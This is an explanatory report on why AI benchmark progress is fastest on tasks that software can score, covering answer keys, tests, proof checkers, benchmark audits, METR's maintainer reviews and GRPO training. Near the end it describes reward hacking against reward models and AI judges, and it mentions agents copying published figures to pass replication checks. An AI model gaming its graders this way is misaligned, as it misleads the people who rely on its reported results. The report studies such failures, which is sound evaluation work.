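# Why AI performance is stronger on tasks with automatically checkable answers

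## Checkable tasks and open-ended tasks

Artificial intelligence systems have improved fastest at exams, mathematics and programming, where software can often score an answer within moments. Progress is harder to establish in work such as scientific research, where part of the job is deciding what a good result would be. Researchers disagree about why progress has been uneven and whether it will remain so.

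Most of the AI systems discussed here, including the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a benchmark is usually a curated selection of questions and answers. Researchers mostly treat the score as a measure of an ability, so if a model scores high on a set of mathematics problems, they consider it good at mathematics.

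Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes how this works for a language model. The model reasons through a problem, and training then makes the reasoning that led to a correct answer more likely and the reasoning that led to a wrong one less likely. When a program decides which answers are correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

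A checker is a program that scores answers. A task is checkable if a checker can score its answers quickly, cheaply and with few errors. An open-ended task has no answer key and no agreed score.

### What a checker confirms

The simplest checker is an answer key. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, which checks the answer but not the reasoning behind it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models of the time gave the right answer to 80.1% of 146 olympiad-style problems, but people who read the working found it sound for only 49.6% of those right answers. On one group of 31 problems, the models gave 13 right answers, none of them by sound reasoning. Newer models may well reason better, but an answer key would still give full marks to a model that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning.

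Even comparing an answer with the answer key can go wrong. If the key lists 1/2, then 0.5 should also count as correct, and developers have written various programs to match such answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of widely used matching programs, found a 41-point spread in their reliability. Most of the spread came from how the programs handle spaces and other blank characters, and little came from the mathematics. The audit also found a fault, triggered by the size of the number, that lets wrong answers through.

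Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such a check as one-sided. If every correct solution passes the tests, a solution that fails must be wrong, but one that passes may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

Tests can miss a fault in a repair. In Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, a repair to the function escape() also required a change to urlize(), a function that handles web addresses. The developers' tests check only the output of escape(), so a version of the repair that leaves out the change to urlize() passes every test, as *Probe to Generate* (2026) demonstrates. *SWE-ABS* (2026) sorts such misses into coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, and semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but still passes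 when its behaviour is only superficially right.

A correct solution can also fail a test. Many tests come from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared project, and the developers wrote them to validate one particular change. OpenAI acknowledges in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that such tests can be too strict. A correct fix may then fail because it takes a different form.

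A proof checker takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The best known is Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how hard they are to satisfy without being right, and puts the proof checker first. However, the checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the problem into that statement from ordinary mathematical language.

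Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined how well people had stated the problems in five widely used Lean problem sets. Their tools searched 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in all, and raised 4,833 warnings, many of which may repeat across versions. In 398 cases the tools certified the defect mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or by showing that its assumptions contradict one another. Some defects arise from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something different in Lean.

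Other defects were already in the problems before they were formalized in Lean. One problem gave the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with x and u swapped. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation, but it makes the left side of the published formula √3, which is not a whole-number power of 2 + √3. A model therefore scores zero for failing to prove a false statement.

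A checker can also measure a quantity, such as how many seconds a program takes to run. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, which is typical of the problems that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on. Measurement ranks answers instead of passing or failing them, so it can detect even a slight improvement. But it confirms only the quantity measured. Finding a hexagon smaller than the previous record doesn't prove that it is the smallest possible. A faster program is useless if its output is now wrong, so programs measured for speed also need tests of their output.

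Some subjects have their own checkers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookups for factual questions and wins or losses for games.

### Solving, checking and preparing

Solving a task and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. In Wei's first example, sudoku, the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as finding it, because the obvious check is to do the addition again. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether people who follow it are healthier takes years. These examples give no reason to think that checking is generally easier than solving. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, a claim he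 calls verifier's law.

People can also make a given task easier to check by doing work in advance. A competition problem may take hours to solve, but once the organisers have written an answer key, checking a proposed answer takes almost no time. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, and Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, avoids this by preparing a good range of tests for each exercise. Even the 900-digit sum becomes trivial to check once somebody has stored the total. This preparation only has to be done once, and it makes every later attempt at the same problem easier to check.

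Preparing a way to check answers in advance helps less when a question has many right answers or when each proposal must be tested separately. Wei gives the example of being asked to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players is enough to check most answers, but an obscure player who isn't on the list still has to be looked up. Similarly, a completed trial can establish whether one diet works, but the next diet proposed needs its own trial.

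Wei's criteria for an easily checked task are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result closely tracks the solution's real quality. He adds that it should be possible to rank solutions by quality, although most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong.

Toner distinguishes between tasks that have a definite right answer and tasks whose answers are easy to check. People described the strengths of the first reasoning models in terms of definite right answers, which confuses the two. Whether a certain series of reactions will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but a chemist has to go into the laboratory to find it. Writing a poem under formal constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether a given poem satisfies them. Toner expects the poem to suit this kind of training far better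 than the chemistry. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, included tasks like the poem in the training data for its Tülu 3 models of November 2024, with instructions to write an answer of a certain length or to avoid certain words. Such checks can confirm that a poem keeps to its constraints, but they don't measure its quality.

### Six tasks from checkable to open-ended

Few tasks are purely of one kind. The six below run from the most checkable to the most open-ended.

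| Task | What a program can score | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice physics question | The chosen option | Whether the model reasoned or guessed |
| Competition problem with a numerical answer | The final number | Whether the derivation holds |
| Written proof | Every step, if the proof is in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches the problem; for a proof in prose, the whole argument |
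| Software fix | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Untested behaviour, and whether the code is fit to keep |
| Replication of a paper | Whether the code runs and its output matches the published figures | Whether the figures come from the right procedure, and whether the original analysis was sound |
| Choice of a research question | Almost nothing at the time of choosing | Whether the question is worth the work |

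The order has little to do with difficulty. Some competition problems are too hard for nearly everyone who tries them, while anybody can choose a research question. The tasks in the first two rows are equally easy to score, since both need only an answer key, but they differ in how much a right answer shows about a model's ability. A blind guess is right one time in four when there are four options, and one time in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models seldom guess blindly, though, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. The paper therefore adds 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and gives credit only for correct and relevant reasoning steps.

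The written proof's place in the table depends on the language the model writes it in. A proof in Lean belongs at the very top, because a program can check everything except whether the problem was translated into Lean correctly. A proof in ordinary prose belongs some way down, because a reader has to follow the argument.

The usual benchmark for software fixes has been SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes it as 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and now labels it "Flawed". For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three of the projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would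 get rejected*. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not treat this as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after comments. The result is better evidence that the tests leave out a good part of what maintainers want from a fix.

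Replication shows how preparation can turn a vague question into something a program can score. Ding and colleagues describe benchmarks that replace "did the agent do science?" with narrower questions: whether the work meets a written list of criteria, whether the output matches the original, and whether the code runs. Some of these checks are weaker than others, since code can run and still produce results far from the paper's figures. An agent can also copy a figure from the paper it is supposed to reproduce. A grader who sees only the final write-up will not notice the copying, but one who also sees a log of the run that produced the figure would. In the social sciences, even when the output matches perfectly, an expert still needs to judge whether the original study used the right statistical model.

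Choosing a research question takes research judgement, often called research taste, which is the skill of choosing questions, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach. As with the diet, a proposal takes one sentence, but finding out whether it was good may take years. The choice of question is even harder to check because nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have yielded. Until the results are in, the only check is the opinion of a human expert or of a language model acting as an AI judge. Ding and colleagues rank the expert sixth among their eight kinds of check and the model last, on the grounds that the system being tested can influence either.

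Ding and colleagues rank checks by how well they resist error and manipulation, not by speed. A physical experiment ranks third, well above expert judgment, although a month-long experiment is useless for scoring a million attempts. They rank individual checks rather than whole systems because a single piece of work may have both checkable and open-ended parts. In their example of an agent that runs telescopes, follow-up observations confirm or refute its decision about where to look, but nothing in the process checks its interpretation of a spectrum.

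A checker helps in training models, using them, and measuring their progress. During training, it lets a model learn from as many attempts as the available computing power allows, because no person has to grade them. When the model is in use, it can attempt the same problem many times, and the checker can select an attempt that passes. For measuring progress, the checker applies one standard to every model, so researchers can compare this year's models with last year's.

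## What exam and problem-solving scores show

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence that AI is strongest on checkable tasks. GPQA Diamond tests science, Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of academic subjects, FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems described above. The best scores on all four have climbed quickly. Showing that AI lags on open-ended work would also require evidence that these scores measure the abilities they appear to measure, and results from open-ended work to compare them with.

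### Four benchmarks from launch to the latest score

Epoch AI describes GPQA Diamond as a challenging, higher-quality subset of GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. A program checks the model's choices against an answer key. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023, and scores jumped around the arrival of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, meaning that the best models then scored so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

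The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 2,500 closed-ended questions, some multiple-choice and some with a short answer. For its own leaderboard, Scale AI uses a language model, o3-mini, to check only whether each answer matches the answer key, not to judge its quality. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks other companies' models, now uses it in place of the original.

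On FrontierMath Tier 4, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program whose output is the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

SWE-bench Verified runs two groups of tests on the model's change. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there shows that the change broke another part of the program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model never sees the tests and has to pass all of them.

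The table gives the best scores near the start of each record and at its latest point. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam up to February 2026 come from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and those for FrontierMath from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

| Benchmark | Early best score | Latest best score | Source |
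|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Released in late 2023 | Saturated since the winter of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (o1, January 2025) | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026); 68% on HLE-Diamond (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | Live Science; Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | QbitAI (September 2026) |
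| SWE-bench Verified | 40–52% (early 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | METR; OpenAI |

*Humanity's Last Exam* reports the 8.3% from its own testing, and Artificial Analysis ran HLE-Diamond. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath Tier 4 on two models that fall between the endpoints in the table, GPT-5 Pro at 13% (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI cites 98% for its own GPT-6 Astra. SWE-bench Verified depends most on developers, who made it a standard part of their model announcements and published most of its top scores for their own models.

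Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath both have answer keys, but their scores rose at very different speeds. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose 40 points in its first 13 months, while the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose more than 90 points in its first 14. The paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam called it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 the best model was still just below that mark. Because progress differed this much between two tests with checkable answers, automatic checking alone can't explain how fast scores rise.

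One likely reason is that the exam tests knowledge as well as reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. One question in the original exam asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Longer reasoning won't supply a name that was missing from a model's training, though models that can run code can often test a mathematical guess. Faults in the exam's answer key, discussed below, have also lowered its scores.

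Some much simpler checkable tasks also remain difficult. In a test described in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, although the answers are trivial to grade and people seem to finish the task in well under half an hour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped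 much less with perception than with text.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that none of the leading models of the time answered correctly. This kept the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. FutureHouse used an AI agent that searches the literature, along with some independent experts. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers, and about another 20% depended on interpretation. On *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, the accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the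 questions that had contained an error.

FrontierMath also needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's June version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI's posts, collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some of the rise between July 2025 and September 2026 therefore came from repairing the test. But 19 faulty problems out of 50 could not have held the best score down to 5%, so most of the rise must have come from better models.

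OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was an overly strict test. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault in a function, but its tests cover three.

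The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, and much of the slowdown may have been because few solvable problems were left.

METR found less fault with the same tests. Its reviewers looked at 31 changes that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. Both results can be right because OpenAI selected the most suspicious problems and asked whether their tests would reject a correct fix, while METR asked whether a maintainer would have merged the particular change that failed. A change that fails an unfair test can also have other defects.

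Training data may also have included the test questions, or even the answers. SWE-bench Verified draws on public code, which developers use to train models. OpenAI tested how much three models could recall about each problem by having GPT-5 prompt them for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from a file that the fix changed, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning used information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests require but the description does not.

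OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

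If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. For the rest, models may have guessed unstated requirements or memorized them. The last ten or twenty points on these two benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of programming skill.

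Leaks are a less convincing explanation for the gains in mathematics, even though OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI kept from the public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Exposure should have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference is not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain private after the correction, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI.

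### Why few open-ended tasks have scores

Even after corrections to these tests, the record would still consist almost entirely of checkable tasks. In Epoch AI's description, a typical reasoning benchmark uses text tasks that an expert can do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), most benchmarking to date has used narrowly scoped tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems. Cost is one reason, since a qualified reader must grade every attempt at an open-ended task. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* lists low-cost automatic evaluation as an advantage of closed-ended answers. It also cautions that a high score alone would not suggest that a model can do research on its own.

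Benchmark makers also select questions that current models get wrong. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 of the questions, and the final 2,500 came from those. A first score of 8.3% was therefore low partly because of this filter. If the makers had drawn questions at random from what experts know, the same models would have started higher and the later rise in scores would look less steep. Nobody has run a comparable filter on open-ended tasks and then followed the scores for two years.

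The available results on open-ended tasks are hard to compare with exam scores. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, and attributes the difference to how easily each can be verified. It cites the Remote Labor Index, which takes real projects from freelancing websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human professional's. Agents could automate about 2.5% of the projects. But besides lacking an answer key, a paid project takes longer than an exam question and may involve images or other files. The same talk reports that visual perception, not reasoning, caused 70% to 80% of the failures in another test of agents. A single figure also doesn't show how fast agents are improving.

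The range of tests has started to widen. In October 2026, tests of knowledge work made up a quarter of the weight in Artificial Analysis's main index. The most heavily weighted of these reports an Elo rating, a system from chess that ranks competitors against one another. An Elo rating has no maximum, so nobody can say whether a rise of 100 points is faster or slower progress than a rise from 48% to 68% on an exam.

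### Passing the tests and finishing the work

A fairer comparison would apply an automatic check and a human judgement to the same work. METR has done this twice with software.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent didn't see the developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of the changes, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

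Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample of passing work is very small. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had averaged per task. METR adds that the two projects have unusually high standards and that a better-equipped agent might have done better.

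The 2026 study, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes, was larger than the 2025 study and in some ways more lenient. It covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and they were told to overlook missing tests, which had counted against every passing change in the 2025 study.

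Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for this, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower before it. The adjustment may be off, because some maintainers could have recognised the human-written changes from their own projects.

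Many rejections were for code quality, such as poor style or ignoring a project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults, where the change passed every test but broke something else or did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. METR says better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. They would help less with changes that passed the tests but did not work.

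FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks from the AI company Cognition, covers newer models than the study and scores a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 46%, followed by three models at 42%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between 46% and 80.9% doesn't measure how much human standards lower scores. But the best current agents fall short of those standards on more than half of this demanding set.

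### Progress that pass-or-fail scoring hides

A decision to merge is all or nothing. A change with one defect gets the same mark as a change with five, so a model that goes from five defects to one appears to have made no progress. This could make models' performance on open-ended work look stagnant while it is steadily improving.

One researcher tested the idea by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the same published experiment three times each. The experiment comes from a 2018 paper on using debate to keep AI systems honest. A small image classifier, the judge, is trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each chooses its moves by searching ahead through the game. The researcher scored each attempt by how many of 14 requirements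 for a correct reproduction it met.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed the all-or-nothing standard. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards passed, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met shows no such jump and rises from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. One of o1's attempts contained a real search and a working debate. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two players cooperate instead of compete.

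The researcher also argues that the task would have seemed impossible to check in 2023. Models' attempts were then so far from correct that a checker would have found little difference between them, and training needs such differences to favour one attempt over another. The same 14 requirements became useful once models could produce partial solutions. On this view, whether a task seems hard to check sometimes depends more on how capable current models are than on the task itself.

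The conclusion is limited because it rests on 36 attempts at a single task, scored by the same person who wrote the requirements. The list of 14 requirements was possible because somebody had already picked the question, designed the experiment and published the result. The count shows that replication can improve even when progress appears to have stalled. It gives no evidence about research judgement, because nobody could write such a list for it beforehand.

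Many of the software fixes rejected in METR's study were some distance from finished, so strict marking does not fully explain the rejections. The maintainers also estimated how close each fix was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every fix that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the adjusted scores were only about half of the automatic ones.

### Level and pace

METR's comparison measures how much of the work that passes a test would also satisfy a person, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI advances fastest on checkable tasks. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard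 error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

In software, the gap in performance is large. Automatic tests made the success rates of 2024 and 2025 models look about twice as high as they were, on fixes for which human developers changed only about 17 lines. It is unknown whether the gap has been widening or closing. In 2025, METR allowed that skills no test measures might be improving about as fast as other skills, but from a lower level.

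Outside software, the size of the gap between automatically checkable and open-ended tasks is mostly guesswork, because nobody has measured the same work by both standards over several generations of models. Part of the steep rise in exam scores comes from filtered questions and corrected answer keys, and part of the apparent weakness in open-ended work comes from all-or-nothing marking and from tasks that are also longer or more visual. The rise in mathematics scores is much harder to attribute to measurement. In 14 months, the best model went from solving about one in twenty Tier 4 problems to solving all but one of the private set, including problems its developer had never seen.

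## The case that automatic checking creates the strength

Most of the rise in mathematics scores came from better models, so the cause should be how developers build them. Toner explains that reasoning models are good at mathematics and code because developers trained them heavily on both, and that developers chose those subjects mainly because a program can grade the answers. Wei generalizes this as verifier's law, which implies that AI will remain strongest at checkable tasks.

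### Verifier's law

According to Wei's law, how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. He also claims that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He reasons from the history of deep learning, the branch of AI that includes language models, in which researchers have optimised virtually anything they could measure. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and anyone who can check solutions can supply one.

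The law depends on Wei's five conditions for an easily checked task: objective truth, speed, scale, low noise and graded reward. He argues that a model learns most when a task meets all five, because training can then make many adjustments and get a lot of information from each.

Rewards stay consistent when a task has objectively correct answers. When people disagree about what makes a good solution, one grader may reward an answer that another penalizes, and the resulting adjustments to the model partly cancel. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that no checker with fixed verdicts can be right every time on such a task, because some disagreement always remains.

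Speed allows many rounds of training, and scale allows many attempts in each round. Scale can't make up for a lack of speed, because each round starts from the model the previous one produced. A laboratory that ran a thousand month-long experiments at once would still have to wait a month before each adjustment. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

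Low noise in scoring keeps rewards close to the real quality of the solutions. Random mistakes slow learning because the model needs more attempts before the mistakes average out. Consistent mistakes do more damage because training reinforces whatever earns an undeserved score.

With graded reward, which Wei calls continuous reward, a model can also learn from partly correct attempts. A program that passes seven tests out of ten is probably closer to right than one that passes two, and a graded score lets training favour it before any attempt is fully correct. Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong marks over many problems also gives a continuous score. That average shows whether the model as a whole has improved, but not which of two wrong attempts at a problem was better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a similar weakness in RLVR, whose single score at the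 end of an attempt does not show where the attempt went wrong.

### How a checker trains a model

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. The first detailed public account of such training came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, DeepSeek-R1 and the simpler DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After learning to predict text, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no further training except reinforcement learning with a checker. Each round of that training has four steps:

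1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt. DeepSeek's programs compared answers to mathematics problems with stored answers and ran code against tests. They also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
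4. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage, a number for how far it was above or below its group. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

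where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. Ignoring the reward for format, two attempts score 1 and six score 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

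With six correct attempts instead of two, each correct one would get only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

The algorithm divides each attempt's probability under the adjusted model by its probability before the adjustment. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage and changes the model to increase the result. A limit on the ratio removes the incentive for very large changes, and a small penalty keeps the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct solution also reinforces any pointless detour it includes.

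An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. DeepSeek considers this prediction especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. This requires scoring several attempts at every problem, which is practical only when scoring takes little effort.

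### What it costs to grade without a checker

At each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent one minute checking each attempt would take about 44 years, working full-time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates that one training run in a smaller project made 199,662 calls to the checker for Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that code is correct.

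Toner points out that human grading takes time as well as money, and that harder tasks need more specialised graders. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and for almost nothing.

Developers can avoid some of the human work by training a reward model on human preferences to score whole responses. In the usual method, described by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the standard formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula assumes that everyone judges the same way, but annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

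A reward model's mistakes also matter more once training begins. The model being trained learns to produce responses that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates. Some of these responses may be unlike any in the human comparisons, so a reward model that is accurate on those comparisons may still misjudge them. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. According to Liu and colleagues, the resulting answers can be repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style.

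AI judges can have the same problem. In medical training runs described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge gave undeserved credit about 39% of the time when first measured, and that rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

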